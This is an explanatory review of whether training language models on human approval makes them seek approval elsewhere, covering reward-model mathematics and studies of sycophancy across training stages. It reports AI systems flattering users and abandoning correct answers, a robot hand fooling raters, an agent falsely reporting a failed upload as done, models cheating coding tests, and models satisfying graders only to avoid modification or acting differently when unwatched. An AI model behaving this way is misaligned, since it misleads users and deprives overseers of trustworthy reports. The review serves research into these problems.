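# Whether training AI on human approval makes it seek approval in unrelated tasks

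## What approval-based training is and what general approval-seeking would mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. A model at this stage, called a base model, continues whatever document it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant through several stages, together called post-training. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce answers that people judge favourably.

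Approval-based training is any training of a model to produce answers that score well with human raters, or with a second model that predicts the raters' judgments. Such training makes assistants more useful, but it rewards answers for being approved of, even when they aren't good. The worry is that it also gives the model a general tendency to seek approval, including in work that no rater scored.

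### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak college application essay that opens with a cliché and never reaches its point. The developer has the model write two answers. Answer A calls the essay moving and suggests a couple of small edits. Answer B explains why the essay does not yet make a case for its author. A rater, usually a contractor the developer pays to compare answers, picks A.

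*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the method in three steps: collecting such choices, fitting a reward model to them, and training the AI model against the reward model. The method was in use before it was applied to chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short segments of an agent's behaviour in video games and simulated robotics, and in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared summaries of Reddit posts.

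The reward model is a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training tunes these numbers until the gap between two answers matches the odds that a rater prefers one to the other:

log-odds that a rater prefers A to B = r(A) − r(B)

If, hypothetically, the flattering answer scores 1.5 and the frank one 0.5, the gap of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance that a rater picks the flattering answer. One choice barely changes the reward model's scores, but thousands of choices shape them and let the model score answers that nobody has compared. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors supplied the judgments for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They ranked between four and nine answers at a time, on about 33,000 prompts.

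In the third step the model writes answers to a fresh supply of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Averaged over prompts and answers, the algorithm pushes up this quantity:

r(answer) − β · log(p′ / p)

Here p′ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, p is the probability it gave before this step began, and β is a constant. The second term penalises drift, so an answer that the starting model would almost never have written needs a much higher score to offset the penalty. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, and each exchange ended as soon as the reward model had scored the answer. The reward therefore could not reflect whether the applicant then sent off the weak essay or what the admissions office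 thought of it.

Casper and colleagues point out that the reward model learns from human approval, not from a true rating of how desirable an answer is, so training can exploit the difference between the two. They cite a robotic hand trained by people who watched it on a flat screen. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it appeared to grasp the object, and the raters could not tell that it hadn't.

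### Sycophancy, and whose approval it wins

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or giving way to a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Answer A is sycophantic because the essay is weak, whereas an answer that gently explained the essay's faults would not be. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested for sycophancy by showing assistants the same poem, argument or mathematical solution with different remarks from the user, such as "I wrote" it or "I really dislike" it. The feedback was often more positive when the user claimed to have written the text. Since the text itself was the same, the difference must have come from what the user said.

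Flattering users about their work is only one form of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses separate benchmarks for abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, echoing the user's opinions, and what it calls social sycophancy. It tests social sycophancy partly on posts by people whom online forum users had judged to be in the wrong.

Sharma and colleagues use "sycophancy" for a model that "seeks human approval in unwanted ways". That wording includes a claim about what causes the behaviour. Because the cause is in dispute, defining sycophancy by behaviour alone is safer here.

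It also matters whose approval the model seeks. The user hopes to hear that the essay is good. The rater does not know the user and works from written instructions and a guess at what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues note that their raters had not written the prompts and could not see where an answer would be used. The reward model is an imperfect statistical imitation of the raters. In a test on InstructGPT's data, reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices of raters whose judgments they had not trained on. The developer writes the raters' instructions and often publishes a statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which covers defaults on honesty and style, among much else, according to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

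A preference can change in ways nobody asked for as it passes down this chain. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to reward humility about what one knows. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the raters therefore favoured answers that hedged, that the reward model learned this preference, and that the finished model then hedged on simple questions with clear answers.

The difference between what users approve of and what the developer wants became more visible in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so users were rating the answers they received. The model became more sycophantic, which *SpecEval* (2025) notes was contrary to OpenAI's own specification. OpenAI had already said, in guidelines covered by The Decoder's *openai is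 thinking about a grown up mode*, that it wanted its models to act as "a firm sounding board" for users' ideas and to praise less freely. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A model can therefore gain users' approval and score well in training while doing what its developer has said it does not want.

### Three readings of "seeks approval"

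All of this describes behaviour, whereas saying that a model *seeks* approval is a claim about why the behaviour occurs. That claim can mean at least three different things. Explaining them requires the term "grader", which means whatever scores the model's output, whether a rater, a reward model or an automatic check such as a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code works). "Belief" and "motivation" are also meant loosely here. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training tends to favour, uses these words to summarise how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, without implying that any part of the model corresponds to a belief.

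On the first reading, the model has a habit that earns approval. For example, it praises an essay when the author seems hopeful, because praise scored well in training. The model need not represent a rater, a score or anyone's good opinion. The sequel to the selection essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists "saying sycophantic things to the user" among the tailored proxies that training could instil in this way. The habit may not even concern approval. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examined the internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers and found that an ordinary instruction-tuned model looked closer to conflict avoidance than to approval-seeking.

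The second reading is reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition excludes actions that reliably earn reward without any such representation. A reward-seeking model praises the essay because it has learned, from training or from cues in the prompt, that praise scores well.

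The third is approval as a final goal, where the model seeks approval for its own sake. A model might instead seek reward as a means to something else, such as satisfying its grader so that nobody modifies it. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both cases because they look alike under supervision.

The readings predict different behaviour when circumstances change. For example, the grader might begin to reward blunt criticism, and the model might come to believe this without further training. (Training on the new ratings would change behaviour on every reading, so it wouldn't distinguish between them.) Or there might be no grader present, and the model might believe this.

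| Reading | The grader now rewards blunt criticism | No grader is present |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-earning habit | Praise continues | Praise continues wherever the familiar cues appear |
| Reward-seeking as a means to something else | Criticism replaces praise | Praise loses its purpose, and the further end takes over |
| Approval as a final goal | Criticism replaces praise | Unclear |

The middle column separates the habit from the other two only if the test gives the approvers conflicting preferences. Otherwise, a model told that its grader likes criticism might infer that users like it too, and criticise to serve them. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem and dealt with it by giving the grader and the user, or the grader and the developer, opposite preferences.

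The right-hand column is harder. A model that satisfies graders as a means to another goal has no reason to continue once they can no longer affect that goal. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such a model to a hungry dog that works well for food until the trainer can't see it or it finds food spilled elsewhere. If a model's final goal is the grader's approval, then without a grader the thing it pursues no longer exists. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says there is "genuine ambiguity" about what would follow, and calls it quite plausible that the model would act as though it were still in training. If the final goal were the user's approval, removing the grader would change little, because the user is still there. This model would look like one that praises users out of habit until a user made clear that she values harsh criticism,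 at which point only the habitual model would keep praising her.

Writers often move from the first reading to the third without justifying the step. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, holds that training on approval "gradually internalizes agreeability as a latent objective". It cites evidence that assistants agree too much and that raters sometimes like this, but a habit of agreeing would explain that evidence equally well. Even closer inspection may not settle the question. A researcher who worked on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* looked at the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, from late in its reinforcement learning and concluded "we can't tell what it is", though others thought the model was simply pursuing reward.

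### Four distances of transfer

A trained behaviour transfers when it appears in situations that were not in the training data. How much a case of transfer proves depends on how much the new situation differs from those in training, and four kinds of difference matter here.

The unrelated tasks most similar to training are those that differ only in topic. For example, a model trained on raters' scores for answers about essays might flatter a user's business plan. In both cases, a user asks for an opinion and the model responds with flattery.

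Training that rewarded agreeing with users might also produce new behaviours, such as praising work on which the user had expressed no view or hiding the model's own errors. These behaviours need not change together. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against a reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

In a more distant case, the setting changes from chatting about the essay to using tools. The model fills in the application forms and uploads the documents, then reports that everything went through even though one upload failed. The user is absent for most of the work, and an automatic check often grades such tasks in training.

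The farthest case has no overseer: a model sorts old essays overnight and writes notes that, as far as it can tell, nobody will read. Approval-seeking is hard even to describe in this setting, which is why the right-hand column of the table matters.

Results on tasks close to training are little evidence of what a model will do on more distant ones, because the closer test usually keeps a feature of training that the more distant one removes. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, where the coin always was. The agent would have seemed to be pursuing the coin on any number of new levels that also had it on the right. Similarly, a model's flattery of business plans can't distinguish between a habit, reward-seeking and a final goal of approval, because all three predict it.

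A model's motives can also be limited to certain kinds of task. The selection essay cites a model, trained by researchers to study the flaw, that sought to cheat on tests in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. The essay gives a reason to expect broader motives, since a general motive keeps working where narrow habits fail, but it also says it is highly plausible that training is too uniform for this to matter. Højmark and colleagues accordingly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a stated range of situations. A model that tracks its grader in coding tasks may not do so in conversation. If the grader in those coding tasks was a set of unit tests, the model's behaviour is also poor evidence about training on human approval.

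It is uncertain whether trained sycophancy carries over even to new topics, the smallest step away from the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes new topics from new behaviours and studies eight models trained directly on sycophantic answers. In a rough check using 71 questions on subjects absent from the training data, the sycophancy score rose by 0.83 in one model and by practically nothing in another. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) also cites other researchers' warning that narrowly trained models like these may not be representative of ordinary assistants.

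A model may be sycophantic before any approval-based training, since base models learn from text in which people flatter one another. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on this. One early study found sycophancy in base models, but an attempt to replicate the finding on OpenAI's base models failed. Showing that approval-based training caused the tendency therefore requires comparing the trained model with the same model before that training, or with a model trained without it.

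Whether training on human approval makes a model seek approval in unrelated tasks depends on what "seek approval" and "unrelated" mean. Seeking approval could be a habit, reward-seeking or a final goal. An unrelated task could be anything from a new topic to a task that nobody oversees. For each combination of meanings, the evidence has to show that the tendency exists and that approval-based training caused it.

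## How raters' preference for agreement gets into the reward model

The rule that links scores to raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. It is the log-odds equation of the previous section, rearranged to give a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

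Suppose raters see many pairs of answers that are equally good, except that one answer in each pair agrees with the user. They choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best when σ(gap) = 0.6, which means

gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

A larger or smaller gap would predict correspondingly more or less agreement than the raters showed. The 0.41 is an agreement bonus, the extra score an answer gets for agreeing with the user, other things being equal.

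The bonus also affects pairs that are not equally good. If a disagreeing answer is better by enough to earn a lead of 1, unbiased raters would choose it 73% of the time. The bonus cuts that lead to 0.59, which corresponds to 64%. If the disagreeing answer's lead would have been less than 0.41, the agreeing answer scores higher despite being worse. When the answers are equally good, raters still choose the disagreeing one 40% of the time, but the reward model always scores the agreeing one higher, and later training pushes the AI toward higher-scoring answers.

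### Whether raters prefer agreement

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested whether real raters behave like this. They first measured sycophancy in five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2), using four tasks with free-form answers. The first was the feedback test described earlier. In the second, the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In the third, the user tentatively suggested an answer, and a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27%. In the fourth, the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

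All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in raters' choices. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Logistic regression has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, so each coefficient shows how much a feature raises or lowers an answer's score when the other 22 are held constant. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices left out of the fitting, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

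Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Moving from 50% to 56% corresponds to a bonus of about 0.24, so the bonus for agreement was probably smaller in these data than the 0.41 in the example. The regression started from the assumption that effects were near zero, which may have made them look smaller than they were.

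Sharma and colleagues also compared sycophantic answers with truthful ones, using 266 misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgments, scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answer, because the correction gave no explanation and the sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The sycophantic answer usually scored below a correction that explained the user's error, but it scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who were judging answers to someone else's message and had restricted access to the internet, also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Some of raters' apparent preference for agreement may therefore come from difficulty in telling which answer is true.

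Users are often right, so a preference for answers that agree with them is not necessarily a bias. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from people comparing chatbots' answers on an open website; and Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries. An AI grader gave the user's claims labels such as valid, invalid or contested, and rated how agreeable each answer was on a seven-point scale. The last column below leaves out ties.

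| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Share choosing the more agreeable answer when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Two of the three shares are close to the 60% in the example. But the answers in these pairs also differed in other ways, so the shares aren't estimates of the agreement bonus.

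The results change when the pairs are split by whether the user was right. For valid factual claims, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, roughly as one would hope. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters generally like agreement and models learn to flatter from them.

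They also describe how a bonus for agreement could arise even if raters are unbiased. If most claims in a dataset are valid, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, and the reward model may learn to score agreement highly in general. This mistake seems likely because checking whether a claim is true is much harder than detecting whether an answer endorses it.

### When a bias in the choices becomes a bonus

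The 60% example assumed that every pair was equally good and every choice equally lopsided. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens without those assumptions. They consider one prompt at a time, in which the user states or implies a false belief. Some possible answers endorse the belief and others correct it. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one can shift the scores of one group relative to the other. For each such pair, let p be the probability that raters prefer the endorsing answer. The bias statistic is then

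B = the average of ln(p / (1 − p))

where the average runs over pairs of answers that the model might write before training against the reward begins. The corresponding quantity in the reward model is the mean reward gap, the average score of the endorsing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. This gap is the agreement bonus for that prompt if the two groups of answers are otherwise alike.

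Theorem 4 covers the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to learn any scores, and raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In this case, the reward gap is positive if and only if B is positive. This is because the best-fitting reward model reproduces every p, so the difference in score within each pair equals that pair's log-odds. Averaging over all pairs shows that the reward gap equals B. If p is 60% for every pair, both are 0.41.

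A reward model can score endorsement lower on average even when raters usually prefer it. Suppose that 90% of endorsing answers beat corrections 70% of the time, while the other 10% are so absurd that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Endorsing answers then win 63% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of winning are 0.85 for the ordinary answers and −9.2 for the absurd ones. The weighted average is about −0.16, so the reward model would favor corrections on average. Win rates like those in the table above therefore can't be converted into a bonus without knowing how the wins are spread across answers.

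Theorem 5 drops the assumption that raters' choices fit the model. Raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on the mixed pairs, and suppose that all the probabilities, actual and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

With B = 0.41 and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the theorem guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. The guarantee no longer applies if the error is larger, though a larger error doesn't remove the bonus. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers and inconsistent preferences in which B is 0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07.

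The theorems assume that raters are biased but don't explain why. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like answers that seem supportive of the user, or that they may share the user's misconception and choose the answer that matches their own belief. If the second explanation accounts for much of the bias, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The large margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers in their own conversations, fits this prediction. But the three datasets differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

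Having more raters judge each pair would not necessarily help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that when shared working conditions bias raters in the same direction, checking whether they agree with one another, the usual quality check, does not remove the bias. The same should be true when raters share a preference for answers that express agreement. Replacing the raters with an AI might not solve the problem either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Gemma, a Google model, judge answers by the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, then fitted a reward model to Gemma's preferences. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it.

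### What finished reward models score higher

Shapira and colleagues also measured the reward gap in three public reward models that had learned from human comparisons. They used factual questions where the user added a wrong guess, and conversations where the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's stance and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average reward for each set. The endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

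The proportion was similar across the source datasets and the three reward models. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user merely suggested one. The reward models ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better, though companies often use much larger models.

On most prompts, the correction scored higher. There may still have been an agreement bonus on those prompts, because the reward for accuracy can outweigh it. A positive gap also does not prove that agreement itself earned the extra score. The model wrote the two sets of answers under different instructions, and one told it to support the user, so the endorsing answers may also have sounded more encouraging. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they did not control for length or tone. They also started from finished reward models and did not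 measure B among the raters who had trained them. The experiment therefore shows that positive gaps are common, but it does not test whether the raters' bias produced them.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on five reward models. Four were recent and near the top of a public ranking, and the fifth was an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. The researchers took questions with known answers from four benchmarks and, for each reward model, kept only those where it scored the correct answer highest. They then added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. If the model now scored the wrong answer higher, uncertainty was a less likely explanation, since it had already picked the right one.

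The user's wrong answer swayed all five to a statistically significant degree. The table shows how often each one scored it above the right answer.

| Reward model | All questions | School maths (GSM8K-MC) | Academic subjects (MMLU) | General knowledge (PlausibleQA) | Mixed reasoning (BigBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (oldest) | 63% | 87% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 76% | 50% | 27% | 55% |
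| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 60% | 35% | 34% | 55% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 51% | 24% | 12% | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 25% | 22% | 20% | 37% |

Fein and colleagues say that the four newer models substantially outperform the oldest, DeBERTa. This is clearly true of the three Skywork models, but AllenAI's model switched to the user's wrong answer nearly as often as DeBERTa did. Its advantage was mostly in the opposite test, where the user suggested the right answer. It ranked that answer higher 99.6% of the time, compared with 60% for DeBERTa. Some of the reversals may also be noise, since a reward model that had only narrowly favored the right answer might change its ranking after any change to the prompt.

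Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They averaged the reward model's internal activity over answers that agreed with the user and over answers that did not. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction in the space of possible activity. They deleted the part of the activity along this direction, so that the final score could no longer depend on it. The same method worked well against a bias towards confident wording and reduced biases about length.

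The correction had inconsistent effects on agreement. On the mixed reasoning questions, it cut the rate at which a user's wrong suggestion misled Skywork-Qwen-8B from 37% to 16%. But it also cut the rate at which a user's correct suggestion fixed the reward model's mistakes, from 57% to 17%. On school maths, wrong suggestions misled AllenAI's model 89% of the time after the correction, up from 76%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user is entangled with useful information in these reward models. That makes sense, since a user's opinion is often evidence about the right answer.

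A reward model's bias toward agreement may also overlap with its other biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which answers that exploited this bias occupied nearly the same region of the model's internal representations as answers that exploited its bias toward length. A detector trained on one kind of exploit also identified the other.

### Whether the bonus is the same in every subject

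The same reward model scores answers about essays, code and medicine. If it has learned from a few kinds of conversation to add 0.41 to the score of an answer that agrees with the user, it might do so everywhere, including in subjects where the raters showed no preference for agreement.

The Bradley-Terry model does not require this. The score depends on the prompt as well as the answer, and Shapira and colleagues define B separately for every prompt. With enough comparisons in each subject, a reward model could learn a large agreement bonus for opinions about poems and none for arithmetic. The margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report show that raters' preferences do vary by subject, so a reward model that copied those preferences accurately would have a bonus that varied too.

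The results from Fein and colleagues also look uneven. The user's suggestion led Skywork-Llama-8B to rank a wrong answer above the right one on 12% of general knowledge questions and 51% of school maths questions. But a uniform bonus for agreement could produce the same pattern, because the user's wrong answer ranks first whenever the bonus exceeds the right answer's lead. A bonus of 0.41 would reverse many rankings in a subject where right answers lead by 0.2, and few where they lead by 2. Right answers to maths problems may well have small leads, because a bare number gives the reward model no working to judge. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how much the user's suggestion changed the scores, and these figures measure only how often it changed the ranking.

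The evidence that the bonus is widespread is stronger than the evidence that it is uniform. Every reward model showed the bias on every benchmark, at rates of at least 12%. Fein and colleagues note that reward models are rarely trained on multiple-choice data, so the bias appeared in a format unlike the conversations that raters usually judge. However, they did not trace the bias to the raters, and a reward model could also have picked it up from the language model it was built on.

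In all of these measurements, the user had expressed a view or made a claim. An agreement bonus can't directly reward anything in a task where the user has no opinion, such as converting a file or fixing a bug the user hasn't tried to diagnose. Other biases in the reward model can still affect scores there. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points on average. Sounding sure can therefore raise a response's score whether or not the user has expressed a view.

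## What optimising against that reward changes in the model

For any one prompt, a single set of answer probabilities maximises the reward minus the penalty for drift. Shapira and colleagues begin their analysis of training with this ideal solution:

p′(answer) = p(answer) × exp(β · r(answer)) / Z

As before, p is the answer's starting probability, and p′ is now its ideal probability after training. Z is the average of exp(β · r) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the constant in the earlier formula, so from here on a larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

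Assume that β is 5, that all correcting answers get the same score, and that all agreeing answers score 0.41 higher, the agreement bonus from the previous section. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(5 × 0.41), or about 7.8. If the starting model agreed with the user 30% of the time, the weight on agreeing answers becomes 0.30 × 7.8 = 2.3, against 0.70 for correcting ones, so agreement rises to about 77%. The raters in the example chose the agreeing answer only 60% of the time, so the trained model favours agreement more strongly than they did.

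The result is very different if the starting model was confident. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the weights are 0.078 and 0.99, and agreement rises to about 7%.

### Which features of an answer become more common

The same reasoning covers any feature of an answer. Let g measure the feature, for example an answer's length, or 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Theorem 1 gives the effect of training:

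change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(β · r)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is positive when answers from the starting model with more of the feature also tend to have a larger exp(β · r). Training therefore makes a feature more common if high-scoring answers tend to have it, even if the feature did not cause the high scores. For example, if agreeing answers are usually warmer and the reward model gives warmer answers higher scores, agreement will rise even if the reward model gives no credit for agreement itself.

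For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes simpler. Let q be the starting model's chance of agreeing, m₁ the average of exp(β · r) over agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over correcting answers. Corollary 2 then says:

change in agreement = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The sign depends only on whether m₁ is larger than m₀, but the size also depends on q(1 − q), which is 0.21 when q is 30% and about 0.01 when q is 1%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks, is largely unaffected. That holds for a given β, but stronger optimisation can overcome the confidence. With β at 10, the model that began by agreeing 1% of the time would agree about 38% of the time.

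When β is small, m₁ exceeds m₀ if agreeing answers have the higher average reward, which is the reward gap of the previous section. At larger values of β, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. If 1% of corrections score 3 and the model starts at 30% agreement, agreement rises to about 49% at β = 1 but falls to about 9.5% at β = 3, because the rare high-scoring corrections now outweigh the agreeing answers. A few very high-scoring flattering answers could instead raise agreement. The effect of heavy optimisation therefore can't be predicted just from raters' average preference for agreement.

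Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect without training a model. They had an instruction-tuned model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-N. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where endorsing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the others. This was to be expected, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. They also found that a publicly available model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory, but they did not vary the agreement bonus, so other parts of that training could explain the difference.

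### Why the formula predicts no transfer

In the ideal solution, the probabilities of answers to a question about an essay depend only on the starting probabilities and rewards for that question. A large agreement bonus on every essay in the training data would therefore leave the model's answers about business plans unchanged. Shapira and colleagues get this result by assuming that training can set the answer probabilities for each prompt independently, which is impossible in a real model.

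A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it to praise essays may also make it more likely to praise business plans. The reward model can also spread a preference by rewarding agreement on subjects that raters never judged. But it rewards only responses to training prompts, so any change on other prompts must come through the shared parameters.

A toy model suggests that the spread might depend on how many training prompts call for the same change. Suppose the log-odds of agreeing on a prompt are a + b, where a is shared by all prompts and b is specific to that prompt. A small training step on one prompt raises a and its b equally, so the log-odds for a prompt left out of training rise half as much as the trained prompt's. Training on nine similar prompts raises a nine times as much as each b, so the log-odds for a left-out prompt rise 90% as much as a trained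 prompt's.

In this toy model, training on each prompt changes a by an amount proportional to q(1 − q) times the prompt's reward gap. Training lowers a on prompts where corrections score higher. In the measurements described earlier, endorsing a false belief scored higher on only 30–40% of prompts, so training on prompts where the user is wrong could raise or lower a overall. Training should raise a on prompts where the user is right, so the AI model, like the reward model, could learn to agree too readily even from unbiased ratings.

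Real networks have many partly shared features rather than the single term a. One feature might respond when the user wrote the text under discussion, and another when the user sounds upset. How far a habit spreads depends on which of these features training changes, and the reward formula doesn't show which ones those are.

### What post-training adds to a base model

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (October 2026), Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy before and after post-training in 13 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. The checkpoints came from five families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and two of the families share a base model. For two families, OLMo-2 and Tülu-3, the researchers could also separate the stages of post-training. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the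 model imitates good answers. The next is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on choices between answers without a separate reward model.

Yao and colleagues placed a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions. They measured the model's lead, in log-odds, for its own answer over the suggested one, with and without the sentence. They call the drop in this lead the push. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. A model that rarely switches may therefore give the user's claim as much weight as any other model does, but start with larger leads.

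Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models also ranked sources much as their post-trained descendants did. For example, a professor influenced them more than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons in each base model and its released descendant on four datasets, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training mainly increased the differences in influence between sources, by a factor of two to twenty.

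This deference may well have nothing to do with approval. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse any answer, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. In base models, the user's own opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to that. Moving towards an answer that someone in the text has just given helps a model predict text, because documents often go on to confirm it.

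The result was different in conversation, where the model answered first and the user then objected only with "Are you sure?", as in Sharma and colleagues' test. Yao and colleagues could measure this in only three base models, because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter. They sorted the questions into five groups by how firmly each model had held its answer. The three base models dropped a correct answer at most 20% of the time in nearly every group, and almost never when they had held it firmly. One of the four datasets, whose questions had only two options, was an exception. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped answers more often than its base model at every level of firmness. The released models dropped loosely held answers more than half the time, and Llama-3.1 Instruct did so nearly always.

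When the user's reply named another answer, post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had got right. The same sentence placed before the question had changed their answers on 12–52%. For most of the models, holding an answer more firmly also no longer made them less likely to switch. The OLMo-2 checkpoints gave up all of their most firmly held answers, which suggests that they were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence. Corollary 2 therefore depends on q, the starting model's chance of agreeing after the whole conversation so far, including the objection, and not on its confidence in its answer.

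These results show that the tendency to give way arises in post-training, but they do not link it to approval. Among the Tülu-3 checkpoints, the one trained only to imitate answers gave way most often, and DPO then reduced the tendency. In OLMo-2, the tendency grew at every stage. Imitation alone was therefore enough to produce it in both families. Approval may still have shaped the imitated answers, if people selected answers they liked or if models trained on approval wrote them. Yao and colleagues say they cannot tell which part of a training recipe produces which behaviour.

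Their distinction resolves some of the disagreement in earlier research. Perez and colleagues (2022), who found sycophancy in base models, measured agreement with a user's stated opinion and found that RLHF neither increased nor reduced it. Wei and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of agreement in large base versions of Google's PaLM, and instruction tuning increased it. Both groups put the opinion in the prompt. Hong and colleagues (2025) instead had users push back in conversation, and found that alignment training made models more prone to give way.

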